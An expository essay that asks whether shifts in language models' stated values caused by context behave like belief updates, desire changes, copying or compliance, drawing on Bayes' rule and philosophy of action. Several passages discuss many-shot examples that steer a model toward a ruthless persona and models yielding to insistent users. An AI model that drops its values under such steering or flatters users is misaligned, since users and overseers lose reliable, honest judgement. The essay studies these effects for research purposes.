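# Do language models' stated values shift in context the way beliefs do?

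## What it means for a model's stated values to shift in context

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. A model's stated values are the answers it gives when asked what it approves of, prefers or would do. These answers depend partly on training and partly on the text the model is processing, so a long conversation, a book pasted into the chat or a series of worked examples can change them. It is still unclear what kind of change this is. Several research groups describe it as updating a belief on evidence, but it might instead resemble a change of desire, or the model might only be copying the text or agreeing with the user.

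In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had three models discuss everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. One dilemma came from a 28-year-old British man whose girlfriend wanted them to go to Disneyland in Florida and called it a dealbreaker. He didn't want to go, or to spend his savings for moving house on the trip. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered in the first two rounds that he was not at fault, at first adding that the girlfriend was being unreasonable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 answered in all four rounds that nobody was at fault. In the third round, Gemini found both people at fault, since the man could have looked for a compromise, and in the fourth it agreed that nobody was. It described this last change as "reverting", although it had never given that verdict before.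 Nobody retrained Gemini between rounds, so apart from chance, the only thing that differed was the discussion it had read so far.

### Weights, context and in-context learning

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce a whole answer. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first and longest phase of training, developers run the model on an enormous collection of writing and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The people who wrote those texts disagreed on most subjects, so a model that predicts them well can continue a text in a pacifist's voice as readily as in a general's.

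In post-training, developers adjust the weights again, using example conversations and ratings of the model's answers, until the model by default writes like a helpful assistant with fairly settled dispositions. This Assistant is a persona, meaning a character with traits and values whose words the model can produce. The model can still produce the words of other personas, but post-training makes them improbable. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) give moral nihilism as an example of an outlook that post-training suppresses.

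When people use the finished model, its weights stay fixed while the context varies. The context is all the text available to the model when it answers, including any instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and supplied documents. In-context learning is a change in a model's answers that comes from the context alone, and it is easy to confuse with training. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, gave models long political texts to read and then asked for their views. The opening line of AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary of that work for general readers, describes one model as "trained on" the texts, although they were only in its context.

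A shot is an example question and answer placed in the context. Early work on in-context learning used a few shots, and many-shot experiments use dozens or hundreds. To shift a model's stated values with many shots, an experimenter might fill the context with questions about ruthless statements, each followed by the answer a ruthless person would give, and then ask about a new statement.

### Ways of measuring stated values

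Bigelow and colleagues show the model a statement, ask whether it is something the model would say, and measure the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. For each persona they use 1,000 statements, half of which the persona would answer "Yes" to and half "No", so that a model's general tendency to answer "Yes" isn't mistaken for the persona's values. Measuring probabilities lets them detect shifts too small to change the model's final answer, but it doesn't capture what the model would write next. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) reviews experiments by Wang and colleagues in which the option most likely to be the first word often differed from the answer in the model's full text, especially in models that were poor at following instructions.

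Researchers can use a forced choice without access to the model's probabilities. Geng and colleagues gave models a dilemma about street artists who plan a loud performance in a public square without the permits for sound and projections. The model had to choose between a statement supporting letting the show go ahead under supervision and one supporting enforcement of the permits, and the prompt told it not to hedge. A forced choice doesn't show how strongly a model prefers its answer, so a slight preference looks the same as a firm one, and a small shift across the midpoint counts as a complete reversal. The format also affects the answers, though researchers dispute the direction. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which models' survey answers tended towards uniformly random choices after the researchers corrected for the order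 and labels of the options.

An agreement scale from 0 to 100 recovers some of the strength of a model's stated view. In the street artists example, 0 stood for enforcing the permits, 50 for a scaled-down show and 100 for letting the show go ahead. Geng and colleagues count movement away from the model's starting side as positive. However, an 80 on one question may not express as much agreement as an 80 on another, and a model that starts at 95 has far more room to fall than to rise. The wording of the scale's labels can also affect answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that models consistently favoured the label "somewhat important" over "moderately important". *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found that the exact setup of a survey can make a model's values look closer to or further from people's than they really are.

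Some experiments test what a model does. In one task from Geng and colleagues, the model works at a border checkpoint with software tools for listing, inspecting and deciding applications. It turned away a French business traveller who had no documents, and a second language model, the judge, scored this as support for stricter immigration controls. That inference is weak, since an officer who wants open borders might refuse the same traveller because the rules require papers. The street artists case has a similar problem. The model, asked to decide as a city official, approved the show with a cap on noise, an evening cut-off and a limited area. The judge could choose only between the two opposed statements and scored this as support, although the answer reads much like the compromise at the middle of the agreement scale.

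All of these measures examine only the model's outputs. Geng and colleagues note that a stated belief (their term for such answers) need not match anything internal, just as people's survey answers may not match what they think. Questionnaire wording can also reveal what is being tested. According to *GYROval*, models answer questionnaire items on a single trait consistently, but the consistency weakens when researchers look at the probabilities of replies to everyday queries. This suggests that the models detect the trait being tested and give the socially desirable answer.

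### How much answers vary without new evidence

A model can answer a question differently after a long conversation even if the conversation had no effect. Software usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, so the same question can get different answers in two fresh conversations. If a model picks option A over option B with probability *p* every time, two answers will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% at *p* = 0.9 and 42% at *p* = 0.7. An experimenter who only counted changed answers would report a sizeable shift even though *p* had stayed the same.

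How often models repeat their answers varies a good deal between studies. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three questionnaire items twice under identical prompts, and the two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of the valid pairs. In a working paper, *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) set the temperature to 0, which removes the deliberate randomness, and gave eight models the same forced choices twice, three to four weeks apart. Between 91.7% and 98.6% of the choices matched. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) attributes the variation that remains at this setting to rounding in the computer's arithmetic and unannounced updates to the model.

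Rewording a question changes a model's answers more than repeating it does. Lee had each model write five new stories around the same conflict of values, and all five choices agreed in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases. Five choices are less likely to agree than two, but if every conflict were equally unsteady, these figures would mean that any two stories agree roughly 81% to 87% of the time, which is still below the rate for exact repeats. Even trivial details can change an answer. In *Measuring the Machine*, the answers sometimes depended on whether "God" was capitalized. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), translating 18 dilemmas into English reversed between two and six of a model's choices. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models that had to allocate care between two patients left the decision to chance in 83% of cases when the question came within a longer conversation,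 and in 64% when it stood alone.

Repeating a question in the same words does not average out the effects of its wording. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), 40% of the repeated questions got the identical answer every time, even with randomness switched on, so repeating them would only have confirmed whatever answer the wording produced. Averages over many different questions are steadier. When *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes, reversed the order of the answer options, models' average scores under the two orders correlated at 0.93 for closed questions and 0.73 for open ones.

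A sound experiment compares how much a model's answers change after new context with how much they change when the same question is asked again. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) by running each scenario repeatedly before altering it. Altered prompts most often flipped a model's verdict on the scenarios where its answers already varied from run to run, so the size of a reported shift depends on how contested the chosen questions are. The direction of the shift also helps identify its cause, because chance alone moves answers both ways, while movement that consistently follows the content of the context needs another explanation. The experimenter also needs an answer from before the pressure begins. Without one, as *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) points out, giving in to a user looks the same as having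 been unsure all along.

By this standard, the Disneyland discussion is poor evidence on its own. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave Gemini the forum's dilemmas without a debate partner, its verdicts matched its opening verdicts in two-model debates in only 53% to 54% of cases, compared with 85% to 87% for GPT-4.1. The instructions for the two settings differed, so this was not an exact repeat, but it shows how easily Gemini's verdicts moved before anyone had argued with it. A model that gives the same verdict when asked again may still change it in response to an argument. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a moral verdict survives a change in the order of presentation and whether it withstands the user's premises.

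### Bayes' rule in odds form

The comparison with belief needs a standard for how far a piece of evidence ought to move a belief, and Bayes' rule supplies one. Suppose that a cook has five identical jars of beans. In one of them 80% of the beans are black, and in each of the other four 20% are. She takes a jar without looking. The odds that she has the dark jar are 1 to 4, and these are her prior odds. Now she draws a bean, and it is black. A black bean is four times as probable from the dark jar (0.8) as from a pale one (0.2), and this factor of 4 is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then gives the odds she should hold after seeing the bean:

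posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Her odds become 1/4 × 4 = 1, or 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. She puts the bean back, shakes the jar and draws another black one. The odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. A third black bean raises them to 16 to 1, or about 94%.

Each bean carried the same evidence, yet the probability rose by 30 points, then 30, then 14. The uneven steps disappear on the scale of log-odds, which for a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

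log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Using natural logarithms, the cook's log odds start at −1.39. Each black bean adds 1.39, and a white bean would subtract the same amount. She can add these amounts only if the draws are independent given the jar, which is why she puts each bean back. If she looked at one bean three times, she could count it only once.

Bigelow and colleagues treat a persona as a hypothesis. In their account, a model starts by assigning a low probability to, say, a narcissist's way of answering, and each example of it in the context counts as evidence for that persona.

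### Belief, desire and the question

A belief represents the world as being a certain way, so it can be true or false. People hold beliefs with more or less confidence, and evidence counts for or against them. The cook's opinion about her jar is a belief, and if she still thought it was a pale jar after ten black beans in a row, she would be making a mistake.

A desire moves someone to make the world a certain way. The cook may want black beans for a soup, and no bean she draws could show this desire to be false. Some desires do respond to evidence, but only through beliefs. She wants the jar on the left because she thinks it is the dark one, and she stops wanting it when she learns that it is not, but she still wants black beans. Philosophers call her desire for the jar instrumental and her desire for the beans intrinsic.

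Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. Beliefs should change to match the world, while desires move an agent to change the world to match them. Elizabeth Anscombe's example in *Intention* (1957) is a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and changing the list would not fix it. If the detective writes down butter for that same purchase, the mistake is in his notes. Moral judgements are hard to place in this scheme. "Lying is wrong" has the grammar of a belief, yet people who accept it usually also want less lying, and philosophers have long argued over whether it expresses a belief or a desire.

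When context changes a model's stated values, the change may behave like an updated belief, a revised desire, or mere copying or compliance. Gemini's last verdict on the Disneyland quarrel fits all of these. The other models had argued that the girlfriend was open about what she wanted and was not forcing anyone to go, and Gemini may have treated these points as evidence about who was to blame. It may also have updated a belief about the discussion itself, such as what a participant in such a text would say next. Or the exchange may have changed what Gemini favours, so that openness about one's wishes outweighed willingness to compromise. Gemini may also have merely repeated the verdict it had read most often, or yielded to a majority of two. One transcript cannot decide between these readings, but experiments that vary the strength, source and repetition of the evidence can help.

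How durable trained values are depends partly on why stated values shift in context. If stated values respond to evidence and argument as beliefs do, a good enough argument could undo the values instilled in post-training without any change to the weights. If the shifts come from copying or compliance, the quality of the argument matters much less, and the contexts to worry about are long runs of examples and insistent users.

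## What the belief reading and the desire reading each predict

To tell an updated belief from a changed desire in a language model, an experimenter needs to know how the two would differ in behaviour. Many of the predictions come from philosophers, who have long argued about this difference, mostly in people. They disagree about how sharp it is, and some hold that a desire is itself a kind of belief or prediction. If that is so, the two readings of a model's shifting answers overlap.

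### Direction of fit

Anscombe's shopper and detective are part of her account of how expressing an intention to do something differs from predicting it, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The two often have the same grammatical form. "I'm going to be sick" is usually a prediction, while "I'm going to take a walk" usually expresses an intention.

She added that the shopper's list relates to his purchases in the same way whether he wrote it himself or his wife gave it to him as an order. Similarly, a language model's answer would have the same direction of fit whether it followed an instruction or came from a value of the model's own, so direction of fit cannot separate desire from compliance.

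Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with an account of how beliefs and desires tend to behave. In a 1987 passage that the philosopher Bromwich quotes, he says that a belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person perceives that not *p*, whereas a desire that *p* tends to last and to dispose the person to bring *p* about. A woman who believes the window is shut stops believing it when she sees it open, but if she wants it shut, she still wants that and gets up to close it. This version suits experiments on language models because it concerns how a state responds to evidence, which an experimenter can check without knowing what the state is made of.

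The definition's weak point is the word "perceives". If perceiving that the window is open includes believing it, the definition implies only that people tend not to hold contradictory beliefs. If it means that the window merely looks open, many beliefs persist despite contrary appearances. For example, people still believe that a stick half in water is straight, even though it looks bent. Some desires, meanwhile, fade after bad news. A supporter may stop wanting her team to win the league once she learns that it no longer can.

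Lloyd Humberstone (1992) instead distinguished belief from desire by people's intentions about their own attitudes. Someone who believes that *p* intends not to believe it if it is false, while someone who desires that *p* intends *p* to come about, given that she desires it. Frost (2012), in a doctoral dissertation on Anscombe, calls this a higher-order theory and Smith's a causal-dispositional one. Humberstone's account seems too demanding, because cats appear to have beliefs and desires without intending anything about them. It would be even harder to apply to a language model, since a researcher would first have to establish that the model has intentions about its own states.

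*Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) raises a problem for both accounts and proposes a normative one, on which direction of fit concerns how beliefs and desires ought to relate to the world. A normative account allows for a stubborn believer, who has a belief and is wrong to keep it. But experiments show only what a model does, so they have to rely on something like Smith's tendencies. If a model fails a test, it may have had no belief about the matter, or it may have had one and updated it badly.

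### How evidence reaches a desire

David Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. In *Desire as belief*, Lewis (1999; first published 1988) defends a Humean thesis that people are disposed to do whatever they believe will serve their desires. In *On Humeans, Anti-Humeans, and Motivation*, Smith (2009) divides a motivating reason into a desire for some end and a belief that a certain act would achieve it. Evidence can undermine only the belief, so the cook could stop wanting the jar on the left and still want black beans.

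Decision theory makes this exact. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, set out the version by Richard Jeffrey that Lewis used. A credence function *C* gives the probability that a person assigns to each proposition, and a value function *V* gives how desirable she finds it. If a proposition *A* can come true in several mutually exclusive ways, *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, then

*V*(*A*) = *V*(*A*₁) × *C*(*A*₁ | *A*) + *V*(*A*₂) × *C*(*A*₂ | *A*) + …

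where *C*(*A*₁ | *A*) is the probability of *A*₁ given that *A* is true.

The city official has to decide whether street artists without permits may perform. Suppose she values a calm evening at 10 and an evening with an injury at −90. If she puts the chance of an injury at 5%, allowing the show is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. Then she reads about accidents at similar shows and raises her estimate to 15%. The value falls to 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 90 = −5, so she now wants to stop the show, even though she cares about calm evenings and injuries exactly as much as before.

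A model's stated values could reverse in the same way without a change in anything like an underlying preference. To argue that a desire changed, an experimenter would also have to ask the model how likely an injury is, and find that its verdict on the show changed but this estimate did not. The desire reading also predicts that the new weight on injuries would affect other decisions that involve them, such as whether to close a dangerous playground.

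Choices alone do less to distinguish the two readings. Lewis imagines a philosophy department choosing between two candidates, Neiss, who is an old friend and good company, and Meane, who is neither but is slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe it would be good for him to get the job. An opponent of Hume would say that a belief about what is good has moved you against your desire. Lewis replies that some desires are warm, like wanting Neiss for a colleague, and others are cold, like wanting to hire the best candidate, and that a cold desire moved you here. This reply is hard to refute because a Humean can posit a cold desire behind any choice. A cold desire would also explain why a model that favours one option picks the other after reading an argument.

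### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Perhaps the two readings don't compete. According to what Lewis called the desire-as-belief thesis, a rational agent desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good, so every argument that changes the belief also changes the desire. Lewis tried to show that this thesis conflicts with Bayesian updating. The simplest version of his argument is in *Desire as belief II* (Lewis, 1999), first published in 1996.

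Write *Å* for the proposition that *A* is good, and measure desires on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument needs two premises:

1. Desire as belief: *V*(*A*) = *C*(*Å*), both before and after the agent learns something.
2. Invariance: learning that *A* is true does not change how much she desires *A*.

After the agent learns *A*, her credence in *Å* is *C*(*Å* | *A*), which by the first premise is also her new desire for *A*. By the second premise, her desire hasn't changed. So *C*(*Å* | *A*) = *C*(*Å*), which means she must treat whether *A* is true as independent of whether *A* is good. But ordinary learning can destroy this independence.

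Suppose a voter gives 25% to each of the four combinations of Meane getting the job or not and his appointment being good or not. Whether he gets the job is then independent of whether his appointment would be good, and her desire that he get it is 0.5. A well-informed colleague now assures her that if Meane doesn't get the job, the department will have missed out on something good. This rules out the combination in which he doesn't get it and his appointment would not have been good, so the other three rise to a third each. Her credence that his appointment would be good rises to two thirds, and so must her desire. But his appointment is good in only one of the two remaining cases in which he gets the job. If she then learns that he got it, her credence falls to one half and her desire must fall with it, which violates Invariance.

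The desire-as-belief thesis conflicts with Bayesian updating, and Lewis gave up the thesis to keep the updating. According to Hájek and Pettit, weaker versions that only require desire to be close to the belief or proportional to it also fail, because the gap between the two sides can still be large.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reply by separating facts from evaluations. They describe each possible world as a pair of states, one factual, such as who gets the job, and one evaluative, such as what makes an appointment good. If the probability of every pair is the product of the probabilities of its two parts, purely factual news never changes a purely evaluative belief. Desire as belief and Invariance can then both hold for factual propositions, however much the agent learns about the facts. The colleague's assurance in the example differs from purely factual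 news because it ties the facts to the evaluation. But once they are tied, Bradley and List see no reason to insist on Invariance. If news of Meane's appointment is evidence about how good it is, the voter's desire for it ought to change when she hears. On their view, Lewis's argument is valid only when one of its premises is implausible.

Invariance has another problem. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) points out that it contradicts the standard form of Jeffrey's theory. A proposition that is bound to be true, such as "it will rain or it won't", has a fixed desirability, because learning that it is true tells you nothing new. Jeffrey's formula makes this fixed value an average of the values of rain and no rain, weighted by their probabilities, so the value of rain must approach the fixed value as rain becomes certain. In this sense, a person who is sure of something no longer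 desires it. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also holds that Lewis's argument is unsound, and tries to prove one of its essential assumptions false from ideas that Lewis accepted.

However, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* goes on to refute every version of the simple thesis that has only two levels of goodness. It instead defends the idea that desire matches expected goodness. Broome (1991) had argued in *Desire, belief and expectation* that both Hume's followers and his opponents should accept this idea. The official's valuation of the street show is the same kind of expectation, an average of good and bad outcomes weighted by how likely she thinks they are.

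Hájek and Pettit escape the argument differently, by rejecting Lewis's assumption that "*A* is good" expresses the same proposition whatever the agent believes and wants. If goodness depends partly on the agent's state of mind, the proposition can change when that state does, and the proof fails. Lewis thought this escape was too easy to count as a victory for Hume's opponents, but it describes a real possibility for language models. When a model answers as the Assistant and then as a ruthless persona, "Is this good?" may mean "Is this good by the Assistant's standards?" in the first case and "Is this good by a ruthless person's standards?" in the second, so the answers can differ without any change of belief about either proposition.

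These replies preserve some form of the link between desire and belief, so a shift in stated values could still be a belief update. Bradley and List's separation of facts from evaluations is also unlikely to hold in a language model. People usually describe a crowd crush in a different tone from a pleasant concert, and a model trained to predict their writing will have learned which judgements tend to accompany which facts. Purely factual news should therefore shift its evaluations too.

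### Desires as predictions

Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts the signals from its senses. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) describes higher areas of the cortex as holding hypotheses about the activity to expect in lower areas, which send back a signal wherever the two don't match. The brain reduces the mismatch by revising the prediction or by moving the body. For example, someone about to pick up a cup predicts how it will feel in her hand. Her hand is still empty, so she makes the prediction true by reaching out and picking up the cup.

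If this is right, a desire is a prediction that action makes true, and belief and desire are the same kind of state. The philosopher Andy Clark accepts this conclusion and argues that desires are webs of prior "beliefs" that bring about actions. Yon and colleagues are more doubtful. They grant that the principle might unify cognitive science with other natural sciences, but think it may leave key elements of behaviour unexplained.

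The best-known difficulty is the dark room problem. A creature that only reduced surprise could find a dark, silent room and stay there, where nothing unexpected would happen. A common answer is that animals expect to eat and to have company, so a dark room would soon surprise them. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, argues that the solutions that rely on predictive brain mechanisms either conflict with the evidence or are too demanding to compute. The free energy principle, a more abstract claim that living things keep surprise low, might avoid the problem, but in his view only as an idealised model that is literally false. He allows that real systems may have various motivational states compatible with such idealisations.

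The common answer also brings back something very like desire. A starving man who "expects" food keeps expecting it through days without any, and the expectation drives him to look for some. By Smith's definition, that expectation is a desire. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, develop an answer in which the brain gives certain predictions priority. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum see two theories here, one that reduces desires to belief-like states and one that adds desire-like states back. They think predictive processing cannot be both economical and a complete explanation of action.

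Language models are also trained to predict, but the comparison holds only in part. In the first phase of training, other people have already written the text, so the model, like the detective, cannot change it to match a failed prediction. This objective doesn't create the dark room problem, because the model isn't rewarded for steering towards text that is easy to predict.

During generation, by contrast, no independently written text corrects the prediction. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 90% as the Assistant's next word, the software will write "Yes" about nine times in ten, so the prediction brings about what it predicts. Post-training is closer still to the shopper's case, because developers adjust the weights until the answers meet their standard. The probability of the next word is thus a forecast in pretraining, but it determines what the model does in generation. In predictive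 processing, a single construct plays both roles in the brain. In a language model, the two roles result from how people train and run it, and they are not evidence that the model has desires.

It is therefore more useful to ask whether the probability of "Yes" changes as it should if the context were evidence about something in particular. Asking whether the probability is itself a belief or a desire is unproductive.

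### Four things the context could be evidence about

Suppose the city official's assistant is a language model, and she writes to it, "I policed an unlicensed show last year and saw two people get crushed. Letting these go ahead is just wrong." The model had favoured the street artists and now opposes them. Her message could have caused this change in any of four ways.

On the belief reading, the model's answer shifts because the context contains evidence about risk. Two people were crushed, so shows of this kind are probably more dangerous than the model's earlier answer implied. If that explains the shift, the model should also give a higher estimate of the risk, and adding barriers and stewards to the plan should restore much of the model's support.

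The message is also evidence about what is right, if a former police officer's moral judgement deserves some trust. Barriers and stewards would then make less difference, because the officer's objection may not depend on the danger. An argument can also be evidence about what is right, by raising a consideration that the model's earlier answer ignored. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral facts exist, but people who reject them still distinguish good moral reasons from bad ones.

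Third, any context gives evidence about which character is speaking. A cautious exchange about crowd control makes it more likely that the next words come from a cautious adviser, and worked examples have a much stronger effect. A hundred answers from a ruthless person are strong evidence that a ruthless person will give the next one, though only weak evidence about whether ruthlessness is right. This kind of shift should extend to subjects the context never mentioned, wherever cautious and ruthless people tend to differ.

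Finally, she has let the model know that she opposes the show and will probably be happier with a reply that agrees. The model's verdict can move toward hers without any change in its estimate of the danger. If a colleague of hers then took over the conversation and argued for the artists, the verdict should move back.

An experimenter can separate the routes by changing one part of the message at a time. She might keep the account of the accident but have the officer conclude that the show should go ahead, so that the facts count against the answer the officer wants. She could also present the accident as a scene from a novel, which removes most of its value as evidence about real crowds.

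Evidence can also be strong for one hypothesis and worthless for another. If the officer repeats "it's just wrong" five times, the repetitions are not new evidence about the danger, but they are evidence of how much she cares about getting agreement. A model that takes this into account may be following Bayes' rule perfectly when it updates on what she wants. The claim that a model "updates its beliefs" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the hypothesis.

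### Tests of belief updating

The table compares what belief updating and compliance predict for each test. Belief updating here means that the model changes its beliefs about the facts, about what is right or about who is speaking. Compliance means that the model follows the user's wishes, however cleverly it infers them.

| Test | Belief updating | Desire revision | Copying | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
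| Larger shifts for stronger evidence | Yes | Only where strong evidence is also moving | No, counts matching answers | No, follows insistence |
| Result depends on the prior | Yes | Yes | Only if the default answer keeps some weight | Usually |
| Independent evidence adds up in log-odds | Yes | No definite prediction | Yes, if each match adds a fixed amount | No definite prediction |
| Opposing evidence reverses the shift | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Yes, if the user changes sides |
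| Discrediting the evidence reverses the shift | Yes | Not in general | No | Only if it signals a new wish |
| Order makes no difference | Yes, for exchangeable examples | No definite prediction | Yes for a simple count | No, the latest wish counts most |
| No foreseeable drift | Yes | No such requirement | Depends on the kind of copying | No |
| Spread to other answers | Through the best explanation | To means to the new end | To similar wording | To what the user seems to want |

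If values shift in context the way beliefs do, stronger evidence should shift them more. Suppose a ruthless person would answer "Yes" to a statement 80% of the time and other people 20% of the time. A "Yes" in the context should then multiply the odds that the speaker is ruthless by four. If everyone would say "Yes", as they might to "I like to be respected", the answer should have no effect. A model that copies would shift equally in both cases, because the word is the same. The test is less informative about desire, since a vivid account of an accident can change what people want as well as what they believe. It works best when the experimenter varies the strength of the evidence separately from its length, vividness and tone.

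**Dependence on the prior.** The cook started at 1 to 4, or 20%, and reached 94% after three black beans. Had she started at 1 to 99, or 1%, the same beans would have taken her only to 64 to 99, or 39%. A model that copies the examples 60% of the time and otherwise gives its default answer would go from 20% to 68%, and from 1% to 60%. The two starting points therefore end 55 points apart under Bayes' rule but only 8 points apart for the copier. Finding that firm answers are harder to move does little to distinguish the two readings, because deep-seated desires also resist change and a compliant model may yield sooner on questions where its default answers are nearly evenly split.

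Bayesian updating on independent evidence is additive in log-odds, but other mechanisms can easily produce the same pattern in a language model because of how it computes probabilities. The model gives every candidate next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The log-odds of "Yes" against "No" are the difference between their scores. Any mechanism that raises the score of "Yes" by a fixed amount for each earlier "Yes" will therefore be additive in log-odds, even if it ignores the questions. A lack of additivity is just as hard to interpret, because the pieces of evidence may not have been independent.

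**Reversal by counter-evidence.** After three black beans and three white ones, the cook is back at her prior of 20%. A copying model would also return to about where it started if opposite answers balanced the earlier ones, and a compliant model would return if the user changed sides, so opposing evidence does little to distinguish these explanations. Discrediting the original evidence distinguishes them better. If the cook learns that a friend had been picking out black beans for her on purpose, she should return to 20% without drawing another bean. Similarly, an experimenter could tell the model that the accident report was forged, or that someone had chosen the worked examples to mislead it. A copying model could still copy the examples, because they remain in the context, and a desire that the report prompted could persist even after the model learned the report was false. However, a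 user who announces a forgery may seem to be asking for a different answer, so the experimenter should make clear that she has no preference.

**Indifference to order.** Examples are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable under each hypothesis, as when a cook draws beans at random and puts each one back. The product of their likelihood ratios is then the same in any order. A model that gives extra weight to the last few examples is not treating them as exchangeable. It might be copying the nearest examples or following the user's most recent wish. The extra weight might also be reasonable, if the examples look like the diary of someone whose views changed over the years. The test is therefore fair only when nothing in the context suggests a change over time. Even then, a model can pass by just counting the earlier answers.

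**No foreseeable drift.** A rational agent cannot expect her credence to rise or fall on average, because if she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she would have reason to be more confident now. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. Before her first draw, the cook gives the dark jar a 20% probability. The chance of a black bean is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. A black bean would raise her credence to 50%, and a white one would lower it to odds of 1 to 16, or about 5.9%. The average, weighted by the chance of each draw, is 0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 5.9% ≈ 20%, the same as her current credence.

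This rule doesn't apply to desires. Someone can know that he will want pudding as soon as he sees it, and it isn't irrational for him not to want it yet. A model also breaks the rule for beliefs if it already knows the user's opinion and moves towards it with every turn, although the user adds nothing new. Researchers have measured violations of this kind in language models. But a steady move towards one side isn't always a violation. An experimenter who supplies only texts that favour one side can foresee the result, but the model could not, and the rule averages over the evidence that the model itself had reason to expect.

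Some kinds of copying pass this test exactly. For example, a model could start as though it had seen one "Yes" and one "No", then answer "Yes" in proportion to the answers so far. Its first probability of "Yes" is one half. A "Yes" would raise it to two thirds and a "No" would lower it to one third, and since each is equally likely, the average is still one half. A Bayesian estimating the unknown share of "Yes" answers in a long series would give the same probabilities if they began with every share equally likely. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to check whether the content of the questions makes a difference. If the model instead exaggerated the majority, answering "Yes" 80% of the time when two thirds of the answers were "Yes", it would drift.

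The belief and desire readings predict different changes in answers on topics the context never mentions. If a context contains several answers from someone who sees nothing wrong with leaving a restaurant without tipping, the speaker may be stingy, or may live in Japan, where people generally don't tip. If the context also includes an answer in which the speaker gives generously to a friend's wedding, Japan becomes the better explanation. A model that updates its beliefs about who is speaking should then become less stingy about birthday presents and more likely to say it takes its shoes off indoors. Copying the answers about tips wouldn't produce this pattern. Neither would a new desire to save money, which should make the model favor cheap flights and second-hand furniture. The persona selection model, which treats the Assistant as one of many characters that a model can produce, depends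 on the kind of spread that the belief reading predicts. A model that tries to please a user who seems Japanese might also give the same answers about shoes, but an experimenter can distinguish this from a belief update by making the user and the speaker in the examples plainly different people.

### Why removing the context decides nothing

One way to test a model is to clear the context and ask again. If the old answer comes back, the new one might seem to have been superficial. This inference works fairly well with people. When a guest agrees with everything his host says but returns to his old opinions on the way home, we suspect he was being polite, because he still remembers the host's arguments and they evidently didn't persuade him.

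A language model has no memory of text deleted from its context. Its probabilities depend on its weights and its context, and the added text doesn't change the weights. Once the experimenter deletes that text, the model repeats its original computation and the old probabilities return, apart from small rounding effects. This would happen whether the text had caused a justified change of belief, a new desire, copying or flattery. Some chatbots carry notes from one conversation to the next, but the software does this by adding the notes to the new context.

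An experimenter could delete only the argument that preceded a change of verdict and leave the new verdict in the context as the model's own earlier answer. Most of the shift should disappear if the argument caused it, and most should remain if the model tends to repeat its earlier answers. A Bayesian might still keep some of the shift without the argument, because a verdict is weak evidence that someone had a reason for it.

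## What the shape of the learning curve can show

If every example in the context adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, a model's answers should follow a particular curve as the examples accumulate. Researchers have fitted such curves to language models' answers and treated a good fit as support for the Bayesian account. However, mechanisms that involve no inference can produce nearly the same curve, and some perfectly Bayesian learners follow a quite different one.

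### An ideal learner with two hypotheses

Consider a model that starts with a 1% probability that a ruthless person is speaking and a 99% probability that the Assistant is. An experimenter gives it worked examples. The ruthless person would give each of these answers with probability 0.8, and the Assistant with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so after *n* examples

posterior odds = (1/99) × 1.6ⁿ

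With a prior of 1%, the odds reach 1 to 1 when 1.6ⁿ = 99, or after log 99 / log 1.6 ≈ 9.8 examples. With a prior of 0.1%, they reach 1 to 1 after about 14.7 examples.

| Examples | Probability of a ruthless speaker, prior 1% | The same, prior 0.1% | Probability of a ruthless answer next, prior 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 5 | 10% | 1% | 53% |
| 10 | 53% | 10% | 66% |
| 15 | 92% | 54% | 78% |
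| 20 | 99% | 92% | 80% |

The probability of a ruthless speaker hardly changes at first, rises steeply around the tenth example and then levels off, even though every example adds the same 0.47 to the log-odds. A lower prior delays the rise without changing its shape. If the persona is ten times less probable at the start, the rise takes only about five more examples, and if it is a hundred times less probable, about ten more.

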